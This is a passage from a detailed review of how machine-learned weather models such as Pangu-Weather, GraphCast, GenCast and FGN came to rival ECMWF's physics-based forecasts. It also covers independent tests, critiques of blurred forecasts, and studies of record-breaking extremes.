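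A 72-hour forecast takes three steps but a 71-hour forecast takes eight, so the shorter forecast can be worse. Chantry notes that switching between networks also makes successive hours inconsistent with one another. The two methods can work together. According to *ARROW* (2025), a paper on a later forecasting model, a system called Stormer trains on chains of four and eight steps and then averages forecasts made with 6-, 12- and 24-hour steps. Its developers' ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time, supported the chained training.

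### What changed between 2021 and 2022

The four projects differed greatly in scale. The chip-hours below are the number of chips multiplied by the training time. They cover only the final training, and hours on different types of chip are not equivalent.

| Model | Authors | Grid | Numbers per weather state | Training chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keisler's network | 1 | 1° | 5 million | 1 A100 | 130 |
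| FourCastNet (February) | 13 | 0.25° | 21 million | 64 A100s | 1,000 |
| Pangu-Weather | 6 | 0.25° | 72 million | 192 V100s | 295,000 |
| GraphCast | 18 | 0.25° | 236 million | 32 TPUs | 21,500 |

The most obvious changes are finer grids and more variables. Rasp and Thuerey had used many input fields on a very coarse grid, and Weyn's group had used few variables on a finer one. Keisler used many variables on a fairly fine grid and thought this was probably part of the reason for the improvement.

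The finest grid was not enough by itself, though. FourCastNet's five-day Z500 error of 484.5 is only 21 per cent below that of Weyn's 2020 network, and about the same as the 499 that Rasp and Thuerey achieved on a grid with some 500 times fewer points. Keisler's one-degree network came closer to ECMWF's forecast than FourCastNet did. Good scores in the upper air did not require a quarter-degree grid either. Chantry (2023), in *AI models at ECMWF*, reported that an early AIFS on a one-degree grid rivalled the other models there and took much less computing to train. For large-scale flow, most of the benefit probably came from refining the grid to about one degree and from describing the atmosphere at more heights than the few FourCastNet used.

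The details of a model's architecture mattered more than the family it belonged to. Chantry judged in March 2024 that transformers and graph networks had reached comparable skill, with a later version of FourCastNet a little behind for unclear reasons. Nobody had tried convolutional networks, the type that Weyn's group and Rasp and Thuerey used, at the same scale, so their failure to catch up is weak evidence of what they could do. When Lam and colleagues removed only the long edges from GraphCast, a graph network, it no longer beat HRES on geopotential at lead times under five days. Disturbances in air pressure can travel thousands of kilometres in six hours, which may be why geopotential suffered most. Bi and colleagues lacked the computing power for exhaustive ablations of Pangu-Weather, so there is no comparable test of its design.

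Computing power helped each project, but the models that used more of it did not always forecast better. Bi and colleagues found that accuracy rose with longer training and more data, and they expected deeper networks to improve it further. More computing could improve a good design, but it did not make up for a weaker one. FourCastNet used about eight times as many chip-hours as Keisler's model and did less well against ECMWF after the third day. GraphCast beat Pangu-Weather using less than a tenth as many chip-hours.

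Weyn's group had already used chained training in 2020, and Pangu-Weather beat the IFS without it. Both winning models had some effective way to limit the build-up of errors, whereas FourCastNet's two-step training seems to have been too little.

Technology companies built three of the four models. They had large clusters and engineers who knew how to use them, and NVIDIA also wanted to sell chips. Keisler, an outsider, came close to their results without a cluster, but the design drew heavily on company research, in particular a 2021 paper about simulating physical systems with graph networks. Three of the four people who wrote that paper later helped build GraphCast.

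These causes are hard to separate because most of them are limited by chip memory. Rasp and Thuerey's graphics card had 11 GB. Pathak and colleagues estimated that running the Rasp and Thuerey design on the quarter-degree grid would take 83 GB, against about 10 GB for FourCastNet. The finer grid therefore depended on a better architecture, which makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from each. Keisler's A100 had 40 GB, and both Keisler and Lam and colleagues saved more memory by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them. Without that saving, they could not have trained on long chains.

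Ablations only partly solve this problem. They show what a finished model loses without one component, but if two components are each essential, their separate contributions add up to more than the whole gain. Keisler described the account of why the network worked as "somewhat subjective" and based on many small experiments without clean ablations. Keisler also could not explain some results, such as why training first on two-degree data improved the one-degree model. A direct answer would require adding the changes of 2022 to a 2020 network in every combination, at full scale.

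### The ingredients that were already public

The timing of the ingredients is easier to establish than their separate effects.

| Ingredient | Public since | Models that used it |
|---|---|---|
| ERA5 from 1979 on the quarter-degree grid | 2019 | All four |
| V100 chip | 2017 | Pangu-Weather |
| A100 chip | May 2020 | Keisler's network, FourCastNet |
| Training on chains of steps | March 2020, for weather | Keisler's network, FourCastNet, GraphCast |
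| Graph networks that simulate fluids | 2020 | Keisler's network, GraphCast |
| Transformers for images | October 2020 | FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather |
| Fourier neural operators | October 2020 | FourCastNet |
| Attention in shifting windows | March 2021 | Pangu-Weather |

When Dueben answered "Unlikely…" in August 2020, the data, the chips, chained training and the first graph networks that could simulate fluids were all available. The graph-network paper that Keisler drew on and the main papers on image transformers and Fourier operators appeared as preprints that October, so Dueben could not have known of them. The Jülich group's paper and ECMWF's roadmap came out three or four months after those preprints, when nearly everything in Keisler's model existed and the final training run would have cost a few hundred dollars.

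ERA5 was the expensive part of building these models. Chantry estimates that the computing alone cost $7.4 million, compared with $90 for one HRES forecast and less than a cent for one from Pangu-Weather. ECMWF had already paid for ERA5 and released the data for free, so anyone estimating a newcomer's costs in 2020 should have counted only the training, which was a small expense by the standards of technology companies.

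Nobody had yet tried the obvious combination with a serious budget, so a forecaster in 2020 had reason to go above the one-in-four chance that the WeatherBench scores alone supported, perhaps to one in three. Near-certainty would have been a mistake, because many problems have public data, fast chips and promising architectures and still stay unsolved for years. The table contains only ingredients that worked, chosen with knowledge of the outcome, and the forecaster would have faced a much longer list. Keisler's $370 figure also leaves out the many earlier trial runs.

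In September 2021 DeepMind published a system in *Nature* that forecast rain from radar images, which gave some sign of who might try to overtake the physics-based forecast. Four of the paper's authors, including Lam, later worked on GraphCast. By that September, the publication lists of a few well-equipped companies had replaced the benchmark table as the most useful evidence for estimating when machine learning would overtake the physics-based forecast.

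## Independent tests of the new forecasts, 2023–2026

Meteorologists had two reasons to doubt the 2022 scores. The models started from ERA5, which gave them the benefit of later observations, and training on squared error smoothed their forecasts. Early in 2023 ECMWF became the first forecasting centre to run the new models in real time from its own operational analysis. It also put their forecasts on its public charts, where anyone could compare them with the IFS.

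### Pangu-Weather on ECMWF's computers

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started Pangu-Weather from the same analysis as the IFS and ran it for ten days at a time, using only its 24-hour network. They scored Z500 and the temperature at 850 hPa over the Northern Hemisphere, mainly for the winter of 2022–23. For that winter and the summer of 2022, they also checked forecast temperatures two metres above the ground against European weather stations. Both seasons fell outside Pangu-Weather's training data. They evaluated tropical cyclone forecasts for 2018, as Bi and colleagues had.

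Beyond three days, Pangu-Weather matched the operational IFS on RMSE. At two days it did better on temperature but worse on Z500, apparently because an error grew quickly over the central Arctic. The ECMWF ensemble mean beat both models at longer lead times.

Parity is a weaker result than the one in Huawei's paper, where Pangu-Weather's five-day Z500 error was 11 per cent below that of the IFS. The IFS was harder to beat this time because it ran at full resolution, unlike the archived forecasts in the paper, and ECMWF had upgraded it several times since 2018. Pangu-Weather also started from a kind of analysis it had not been trained on. The effect of losing the extra observations in ERA5 is harder to isolate. When Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started Pangu-Weather from ERA5 instead, it generally did worse for about the first four days, but they scored it against the operational analysis,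 which favours forecasts that start from it.

The test also weakens one of the claims behind the overtaking date, Pangu-Weather's win over HRES on cyclone tracks, which was its only direct win over HRES in 2022. ECMWF found that Pangu-Weather's position errors were larger than the IFS's on the first day and slightly smaller after two days, with no statistically significant difference. Discounting the Pangu-Weather result for this reason would move the overtaking date by a few weeks, to the GraphCast paper of December 2022.

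Ben Bouallègue and colleagues found three faults:

- Pangu-Weather's maps lacked small-scale detail.
- Its average error in one direction, or bias, grew almost in proportion to lead time, while the bias of the IFS levelled off.
- Its tropical cyclones were too weak, with central pressures that were too high and winds that were too light.

Pangu-Weather also lost more of the weaker storms than the IFS did. Of 107 observed cyclones, the IFS forecasts still contained 86 at day five, and Pangu-Weather's contained 61. Of the 51 that reached hurricane strength, the IFS forecasts contained 34 and Pangu-Weather's 33.

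Pangu-Weather was better than the IFS at predicting, six days ahead, which summer days in Europe would be unusually hot, once the scoring allowed for its bias. The two models also tended to fail on the same days, and both produced a very poor forecast for 6 February 2023. This suggests that Pangu-Weather had learned some of the atmosphere's real sensitivity to small errors.

Results for individual storms were similar. In *Exploring machine-learning forecasts of extreme weather*, ECMWF's Magnusson examined Storm Eunice, which struck Britain in February 2022. Two days ahead, before the storm had formed, Pangu-Weather forecast a central pressure of 969 hPa and the IFS forecast 978 hPa, compared with 974 hPa in the analysis. Pangu-Weather made the storm too deep, yet underestimated the strongest winds over southern England and the Channel.

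### "Far sooner and more impressively than we expected"

In November 2023 Matthew Chantry, by then ECMWF's machine-learning coordinator, told the Financial Times that AI weather forecasting had advanced "far sooner and more impressively" than the centre had expected two years earlier (Cookson, 2023, *AI outperforms conventional weather forecasting methods for the first time*). At a press briefing that month, he called the results "likely the beginning of a revolution" and said that meteorological organisations had expected AI to be most useful when merged with physics (The Next Web, 2023, *DeepMind says its new AI system is the world's most accurate 10-day*).

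In June, Chantry and colleagues had dated the change to the 14 months from February 2022 to April 2023. They joked that the 2021 roadmap had tried "to do the impossible" by predicting the field's next decade, and that they now had extra routes to add to it. Massimo Bonavita, who led ECMWF's data assimilation team, chose the same starting point. In conference slides, he described the results of the 2018 experiment as "not too exciting" and Keisler's network as the "turning point" (Bonavita, 2023).

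Someone outside ECMWF was also surprised. Mark DeMaria, who had recently retired from leading a division of the US National Hurricane Center, tested FourCastNet on live storms in 2023. "I thought there was no chance that it could work," he told WIRED, in an article reposted by GeoGarage as *AI hurricane predictions are storming* (2023). People can exaggerate their past doubts to make a better story. Chantry's account matches what ECMWF wrote in 2021, but DeMaria's recollection has no earlier document to support it.

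### Why squared error rewards blur

Suppose a storm will lower the air pressure by 20 hPa at one of two equally likely towns. A bold forecaster predicts the full drop at one town. The squared errors add up to 0 if the guess is right and 400 + 400 = 800 if it is wrong, because a wrong guess misses by 20 hPa at both towns, so the expected total is 400. A cautious forecaster predicts a drop of 10 hPa at both towns, and the total is 100 + 100 = 200 wherever the storm hits. The cautious forecast halves the expected squared error, even though it describes two weak storms and there will be one strong one.

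The general rule follows from a standard identity. For an uncertain outcome Y and a single forecast c,

$$\mathbb{E}\,(Y-c)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}\,Y-c)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero when c equals the average of the possible outcomes. A network that minimises squared error therefore learns to predict averages. As lead time grows, the possible storm positions spread out and the average of the possible outcomes gets flatter. Training on chains of steps strengthens the effect because it includes longer lead times, at which the outcome is less certain.

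ECMWF staff wrote in 2023 that Huawei had trained Pangu-Weather to minimise RMSE, but according to Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, the training used absolute error. Training on absolute error can still discourage a model from forecasting a storm when its location is uncertain. If a storm will lower the pressure by 20 hPa at one of three equally likely towns, forecasting it at one of them gives an expected total absolute error of 26.7 hPa, while forecasting no storm anywhere gives 20 hPa. Expected absolute error is lowest when the forecast is the median of the possible outcomes, and at each town the median is no storm.

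### Bonavita's criticism

Bonavita argued that Pangu-Weather's forecasts were less physically realistic than those of the IFS, and that this partly explained their good scores. The first evidence came from energy spectra, which show how much of a map's variation comes from features of each size. Pangu-Weather lost energy in features smaller than about 500 to 700 km. By that measure, its effective resolution was about twenty times coarser than its 28 km grid. Most of the loss occurred in the first 24 hours of a forecast.

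Other tests examined whether the forecast variables were physically consistent with each other. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure, at a speed that depends on how close together the lines are. Small departures from this balance make air converge and rise, and much of the rain forms in this rising air. In Pangu-Weather's forecasts, the departures were too weak and grew weaker with lead time. Bonavita calculated the rising and sinking motion from the forecast winds and found it about 40 per cent weaker than in physics-based forecasts at ERA5's resolution, and about half as strong as in the IFS.

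Typhoon Doksuri, which hit the Philippines, Taiwan and China in July 2023, shows the practical consequences. Five and a half days ahead, the IFS forecast a central pressure of 957 hPa and Pangu-Weather forecast 986 hPa. The actual pressure was 944 hPa. Both forecasts were too weak, but Pangu-Weather predicted only a shallow low instead of a violent typhoon.

Bonavita concluded that such a model is closer to a post-processing tool tuned to minimise certain errors, and is not a general simulator of the atmosphere. It may suit users who don't need every variable to agree with the others. Bonavita left open whether smoothing was a major reason for the good scores or only a contributing one.

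These measurements cover only one model, and the averages for wind balance and vertical motion come from just three or four days in September 2023. The finding on small-scale energy is better supported, because Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also saw it in their maps.

Those who replied accepted that the forecasts were blurred but disputed how much of the improvement in scores this explained. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues measured how strongly each forecast departed from the average weather. Pangu-Weather's departures were about as large as those of the IFS, and its maps did not get noticeably smoother at longer lead times. Bonavita found some further loss of energy with lead time, but agreed that Pangu-Weather's long time steps limited this loss after the first day. In a later review, ECMWF wrote that smoothing and starting forecasts from ERA5 had contributed to the improved scores but did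 not fully account for them.

One of Bonavita's results supports that reply. In five-day forecasts, Pangu-Weather kept more energy in large weather systems than the ECMWF ensemble average, so it was not simply forecasting an average. Z500 depends mostly on those large systems, so blurring features a few hundred kilometres across can lower Z500 error only a little. The criticism is much stronger for rain, wind and cyclone intensity, where people need the detail that blurring removes.

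Chantry and colleagues wrote in June 2023 that machine-learned models understated extremes because of how they were trained, and that this was "not a fundamental problem" with machine learning. They predicted that generative models, which produce examples of possible weather instead of an average, would encourage more extreme forecasts. Researchers tested that idea within the year.

### The objection about uncertainty

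A useful ensemble has to represent uncertainty in both the starting analysis and the model itself. WIRED's article of September 2023 stated flatly that AI systems could not represent model uncertainty. Magnusson wrote that, for the same reason, no reliable ensemble method was available yet. In Scientific American's *AI Weather Forecasting Can't Replace Humans—Yet* (early 2024), ECMWF's Mariana Clare said that repeated runs of GraphCast gave similar answers, so it could not easily produce a range of possibilities. Bonavita expected ensembles of such models to be harder to build than people assumed, citing research in which tiny changes to Pangu-Weather's starting state did not grow realistically.

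The objection was correct for the models of 2022. DeepMind tested it by starting GraphCast from 50 slightly different states. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) reported in *GenCast* that this ensemble had a better CRPS than ENS on only 27 per cent of targets. It was also consistently overconfident, meaning its members stayed too close together for the size of their errors. Varying the starting states could not make up for the network's training, which had taught it to give a single cautious forecast.

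### GenCast

The same paper describes GenCast, a model built for the purpose. It uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. Each 12-hour step begins with a map of random noise, which a network refines in several passes into a plausible change in the weather, based on the two most recent weather states. Adding that change to the current state gives the next one, and 30 steps make a 15-day forecast. New noise produces a different but equally plausible forecast, so an operator can generate as many members as needed. Because the network learns to produce individual examples of weather rather than their average, each member stays sharp even at day 15.

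For 2019, GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ENS on 97.4 per cent of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. Its largest advantages, often between 10 and 30 per cent, came in the first three to five days. Price and colleagues also checked calibration by dividing the ensemble's spread by the typical error of its average. A well-calibrated ensemble has a ratio of 1, and GenCast's was usually close to that.

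They also estimated what the forecasts would be worth to someone deciding whether to prepare for a cyclone. If preparing costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of a strike exceeds 1 per cent. For that user, GenCast's forecasts were worth 11 per cent more than ENS's one day ahead and 106 per cent more five days ahead.

DeepMind ran this comparison itself, using a version of ENS with a grid about twice as coarse as the one ECMWF adopted in 2023. GenCast also started from ERA5, though at hours when ENS had slightly later observations. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning*, published in *Nature*, likewise concludes that GenCast's individual forecasts are sharp, that its probabilities are well calibrated, and that it predicts the weather, including extreme events, better than ENS. DeepMind later adapted GenCast to operational analyses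 and compared it with ENS again for 2023. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier results carried over.

### Training on the ensemble score

ECMWF also tried diffusion, but found that a second method was more accurate and needed less computation to run. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) trained a network to minimise the CRPS directly. The network takes in new random numbers at every six-hour step. During training, it makes two or four forecasts from the same starting conditions, which are scored together.

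The example of the storm and the two towns shows why this discourages blur. If an ensemble has one member sending the storm to each town, the two members forecast pressure drops of 20 and 0 hPa at either town. Whichever town the storm hits, the average miss is 10, the spread term is 5 and the CRPS is 5. If both members instead forecast a blurred 10 hPa, the average miss is still 10 but there is no spread to subtract, so the CRPS is 10, a worse score.

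With so few members, the ordinary CRPS is biased against small ensembles. A "fair" version corrects this by dividing the spread term by M(M − 1) instead of M², but it has a flaw of its own. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 13 °C, one member forecasts 13 and the other 40. The average miss is 13.5 and so is the fair spread term, which gives a perfect score of zero despite the absurd second member. Lang and colleagues therefore mixed the two versions:

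$$\mathrm{afCRPS} = \alpha\,\mathrm{fCRPS} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CRPS}, \qquad \alpha = 0.95$$

The ordinary CRPS in this example is 6.75, so the mixture gives 0.34, a small penalty for the absurd member. The trained model beat the IFS ensemble on most variables and lead times up to 15 days. Its maps were not visibly blurred at day ten, while maps from the AIFS version trained on squared error had lost detail by then. For forecasts several weeks ahead, it beat the IFS ensemble on raw scores but was no better than competitive once Lang and colleagues removed each model's systematic errors.

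DeepMind also switched from diffusion to training on the CRPS with FGN, the model behind its WeatherNext 2 forecasts. Alet and colleagues separately represented two kinds of uncertainty that critics had said AI could not handle. They trained four networks from different random starts and took a quarter of the ensemble from each to represent uncertainty about the model. They also fed each network 32 random numbers at every step to represent chance in the weather.

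The CRPS scores each place separately, so an ensemble in which one member has storms at both towns and the other has none would score exactly as well as the realistic one, in which each member has a storm at a different town. In FGN, the same 32 numbers affect all 87 million output values across the globe. Alet and colleagues think using so few numbers makes it easiest for the network to vary whole weather patterns together, though they offer this as intuition, not proof. The test results support their view, as FGN had a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9 per cent of targets, by 6.5 per cent on average, and did about as well when scored on regional averages instead of single points.

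FGN takes under a minute to produce a 15-day forecast on one chip, eight times faster than GenCast. Its forecasts have some visible faults, including faint honeycomb patterns in humidity. One of the original four networks gave unstable forecasts until the team retrained it. Alet and colleagues report that FGN also comprehensively outperforms ENS, but their detailed scores compare it with GenCast.

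The objection about uncertainty was therefore accurate about the models of its day but was a poor forecast. Scientific American's article, published after GenCast's preprint appeared, noted that DeepMind was working on probabilistic forecasts. It still concluded that there was "little chance" of AI supplanting physics-based models and people within five or ten years. That prediction is still unresolved, since agencies continue to run both kinds of model.

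### The jump in years of ordinary progress

One way to measure how abrupt the change was is to ask how long NWP would have taken to make the same gain. At the usual rate of one day of lead time per decade,

$$\text{years} = \frac{\text{gain in hours}}{24} \times 10$$

so each hour is worth about five months.

| Comparison | Gain in hours | Years of NWP progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pangu-Weather against archived IFS forecasts, as published in 2022 | 10 to 15 | 4 to 6 |
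| The same, minus six hours for later observations | 4 to 9 | 2 to 4 |
| ECMWF's test of Pangu-Weather, beyond three days | about 0 | about 0 |
| AIFS against conventional forecasts, cyclone tracks | 12 | 5 |
| NOAA's learned ensemble against its physics-based one | 18 to 24 | 7.5 to 10 |

The six-hour correction is Bonavita's estimate of the head start that ERA5 gives at midnight and noon. The AIFS figure comes from the Financial Times' *Weather forecasting takes big step forward with Europe's new AI system* (2025). The last row uses the gain that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) announced in December 2025. That gain overstates how much the world's best forecasts improved, because NOAA's conventional forecasts had long been less accurate than ECMWF's. Cyclone track forecasts may also improve at a different rate from the large-scale scores on which the day-per-decade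 rule is based.

ECMWF's accuracy curves, in the study by Ben Bouallègue and colleagues, give a different view of the third row. They show two decades of IFS accuracy on Z500, together with Pangu-Weather and the frozen 2016 version of the IFS that produced ERA5. Pangu-Weather learned from that version's output, yet in the winter of 2022–23 it matched the IFS version then in use. In that sense it closed a gap of about six years of ECMWF's work on the forecast model, though it did not improve on the best forecast then available.

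AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has searched the history of technology for discontinuities, which it defines as events that bring at least ten years of progress at the previous rate in one step. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace reported that the group had found ten clear discontinuities of more than a century of progress in 37 trends, along with 53 that were smaller or less certain. The group had looked for trends likely to contain discontinuities, so discontinuities are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

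By this definition, overtaking the IFS was not a discontinuity in accuracy. The gains at the frontier equal at most six years of progress, and only the top of NOAA's range reaches ten. The result is different for the energy needed to make a forecast. The growth in speed and power consumption of ECMWF's computers between 1978 and 2025 implies that the work they did per unit of energy rose about five-million-fold, or tenfold every seven years. At that rate, the thousandfold saving that ECMWF estimates for learned forecasts equals 21 years of progress, well above the ten-year threshold, though the estimate leaves out training and data assimilation. A question asked in 2020 about whether a jump was coming would therefore have needed to specify accuracy or energy use.

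### How a steady trend looks from the incumbent's side

A forecasting centre naturally watches the best forecast available. Until a newcomer takes the lead, that record contains no trace of the newcomer's progress.

By WeatherBench scores, the best learned model was about 1.3 days of lead time behind the IFS in August 2020. The Pangu-Weather paper reported in November 2022 that its model was roughly half a day ahead. If the change was steady, learned models gained about 0.8 days a year on the IFS, which itself improved by 0.1 days a year. The table shows the skill of both from 2020 onward, in days of lead time relative to the 2020 IFS.

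| Year | IFS | Learned models | Best available | Gain on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.0 | −1.3 | 0.0 | – |
| 2021 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2022 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2023 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

In this example, the learned models improve by 0.9 days every year. Someone who follows only the best available forecast sees it improve by the usual 0.1 days in 2021, then by 0.4, then by 0.9, and is surprised because they weren't following the learned models' column.

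Actual progress was less steady than this. Learned models set no new record in 2021, and most of the gain came in 2022. Progress also slowed after they overtook physics-based models. A steady gain of 0.8 days a year would have put learned models about two days ahead by early 2025, far more than the 12 hours reported for AIFS on cyclone tracks. Part of the difference may come from the choice of score. But catching up was probably easier than pulling ahead, since both kinds of model start from the same imperfect analysis and small errors grow in both.

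### Live scores

Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench* ranks learned and physics-based models on a public leaderboard updated daily, so comparisons no longer depend on occasional papers. Because developers cannot tune a model to weather that has not happened yet, this removes one of the main worries about the 2022 papers.

ECMWF's 2025 review found that the single-forecast version of AIFS, its learned model, beat the physics-based IFS on the vast majority of scores, with cyclone tracks among the biggest improvements. Cyclone intensity was still a weak point, as it had been for Pangu-Weather two years earlier. The review predicts that learned models will become the default tool for most forecasting, with physics-based models kept for their wider range of products and as a backup for unprecedented events. Dueben, who had answered "Unlikely…" in 2020 and later helped develop AIFS, said in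 2025, "Right now the machine learning model is producing better scores" (quoted in Human Progress' *AI is quietly powering a revolution in weather prediction*).

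## Two harder parts of the problem: record extremes and forecasting straight from observations

In its 2025 review, ECMWF wanted to keep physics-based models as a backup for unprecedented events. A learned model is trained only on past weather, whereas the equations of motion apply equally to a storm stronger than any on record. The learned models also still started from an analysis produced by a physics-based system. Average scores are a poor measure of either weakness, so researchers designed separate tests.

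### Hiding the strongest cyclones

One way to test a model on unseen weather is to delete known events from its training data and check whether it can still predict similar ones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), using FourCastNet, which takes much less compute to train than Pangu-Weather or GraphCast. They deleted every ERA5 map from the training years, 1979 to 2015, that had a sea-level pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the data and roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5.

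For a control version, the group removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. Two other versions left out strong storms in only one ocean, the western Pacific in one and the North Atlantic in the other. Including the full dataset, the group had five training sets and trained five networks on each from different random starts.

They tested the networks on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, which they defined as a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5. For each storm, they ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states. Hurricane Lee (2023) is typical. Its winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day, and nearly all forecasts from the full and control versions reached Category 5, though about a day late. The version trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first, and the forecast pressure never fell below 980 hPa in five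 days. When the group started this version from a storm already deeper than any tropical storm in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken.

This version did about as well as the full one on global scores, cyclone tracks and weaker cyclones, so anyone checking only the usual scores would have missed the fault.

The network's training data still contained mid-latitude storms with pressures just as low, but those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. Tropical cyclones from another ocean helped much more. The version trained without strong western Pacific storms still forecast strengthening there, and it matched the full version on 3 of 13 storms. Sun and colleagues also found that the balance between wind and pressure near the storm centres was poor in both the full version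 and the one trained without strong cyclones, so they doubt that enforcing this balance would solve the problem.

The controls make this strong evidence about FourCastNet, but the test was severe. It left a gap of 18 hPa between the deepest tropical storm in training and the mildest in the test, and a real storm may break the record by much less. FourCastNet was also less accurate overall than Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail in the same way because they learn in the same way, but did not test any.

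### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, used real records instead. They counted a record whenever the weather at a grid point went beyond its 1979–2017 extreme for that calendar month. In 2020 this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land outside Antarctica. A single heatwave can produce thousands of records because neighbouring grid points count separately.

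Over all of 2020, GraphCast and the Chinese model FuXi forecast temperature near the ground better than HRES at most lead times. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES beat both of them and Pangu-Weather at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first days. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Results for 2018 were similar.

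Zhang and colleagues think the networks interpolate between past weather patterns, so the networks' forecasts tend not to go far beyond the most extreme value in the training data. In a Karlsruhe Institute of Technology press release (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

Selecting days by their outcome rewards any model that forecasts extremes too often. To account for this, the group repeated the test on cases where the forecasts exceeded the record and also counted false alarms, and HRES still performed better.

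### How a better forecast can do worse on records

The main dispute is about what a single learned forecast represents. Training on squared error pulls it towards an average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the most extreme of them. This can produce the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found even if nothing caps the model's forecasts.

To see how, measure temperature as a departure from normal, in standard deviations, and assume that forecasts and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution. A physics-based run varies as much as real weather and has a correlation ρ with it. A learned forecast of the average has a correlation r. On days when the true departure is y, the forecasts average

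$$\text{physics-based: } \rho\, y \qquad\qquad \text{learned: } r^2 y$$

Suppose ρ is 0.90 and r² is 0.85. Then r is 0.92, so the learned forecast follows the weather more closely than the physics-based run does. Its RMSE over all days is also lower, at 0.39 against 0.45. On days four standard deviations above normal, however, its RMSE is higher, at 0.70 against 0.59, because it averages 3.4 and the physics-based run averages 3.6. The learned forecast's average shortfall grows in proportion to y.

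One of Zhang and colleagues' results suggests that something like this happened. They also tested an operational version of GraphCast, which its developers had fine-tuned on ECMWF analyses from 2016 to 2021. HRES still beat this version on the records of 2020, even though it had trained on that year's weather, so a lack of precedents cannot explain its errors on those records.

Two later studies made like-for-like comparisons. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) converts each model's single forecasts into probabilities with the same statistical procedure, then scores the probabilities. GraphCast and FuXi were more informative than HRES about extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at record-breaking thresholds. The score measures how much information a forecast contains, which may be more than a forecaster could extract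 in real time.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. The forecasts come from the operational versions of GenCast and FGN, DeepMind's two probabilistic models, and from ENS, both raw and after a standard statistical correction. The first column of figures shows how much each forecast improved on raw ENS's Brier score for record heat three days ahead. The second shows how many records were hotter than every member of the ensemble, over lead times from 12 hours to five days.

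| Forecast | Improvement on ENS | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|
| ENS | – | 39–45% |
| ENS, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% | 9–17% |

Much of the physics-based ensemble's problem was that its members were too similar and too cool. The correction largely fixed this, but the learned ensembles still had better scores. On 19 July 2022, when London broke its temperature record, every ENS member was too cool even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures close to the actual one.

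The result depends partly on which dataset is used to score the forecasts. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. When scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost most of their lead, and ENS beat them on record heat at some hours. Wessel and colleagues therefore scored the forecasts against observations from 5,778 weather stations, and the learned ensembles again improved on ENS, by 7 to 19 per cent. The study covers one variable in one year, before ECMWF gave ENS a finer grid.

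Cyclone intensity is still a weakness for machine-learned models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN and GenCast located the strongest winds of 2025's tropical cyclones more accurately than ENS did but underestimated their peak speed. The bias in ENS stayed below 10 per cent.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, November 2026) reviewed 73 journal articles and concluded that physics-based models keep their advantage on record-breaking events. It called the evidence narrow, and its formal review excluded preprints such as the study by Wessel and colleagues. It also describes research that found HRES more valuable to users where protection is cheap compared with the losses it prevents, because HRES caught more of the extremes. AIFS was more valuable where protection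 is expensive, because it raised fewer false alarms.

For record heat, the probabilistic comparison is the better guide, because weather services issue warnings from ensembles. It does not overturn the result of the cyclone experiment, because a heat record at one place usually has precedents somewhere else, while Sun and colleagues removed the cyclone precedents for all regions from the training data.

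The dispute also shows how slowly evidence about a model's limits reaches the people who forecast progress. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that probabilistic models "likely face similar extrapolation challenges". They had tested models from 2022 and 2023, and GenCast had been public since December 2023. By October, Wessel and colleagues had found no such deficit in GenCast's forecasts of record heat. Anyone predicting when learned models will forecast extremes well should check how old the tested models were and make a separate estimate for each kind of extreme, since progress on average scores, or even on heat, is weak evidence of progress on the strongest cyclones.

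### Aardvark Weather

Data assimilation proved harder to replace than the forecast model. A system that does without it has to turn scattered measurements into a forecast with no physics-based analysis in between. Allen, Markou and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction*, presented one called Aardvark Weather, built mainly at the University of Cambridge. It has three parts:

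- An encoder takes in readings from weather stations, ships, balloons and satellites and estimates the state of the atmosphere on a 1.5-degree grid.
- A processor steps that state forward a day at a time, much as other learned models do.
- A decoder turns the gridded forecast into temperature and wind forecasts for individual stations.

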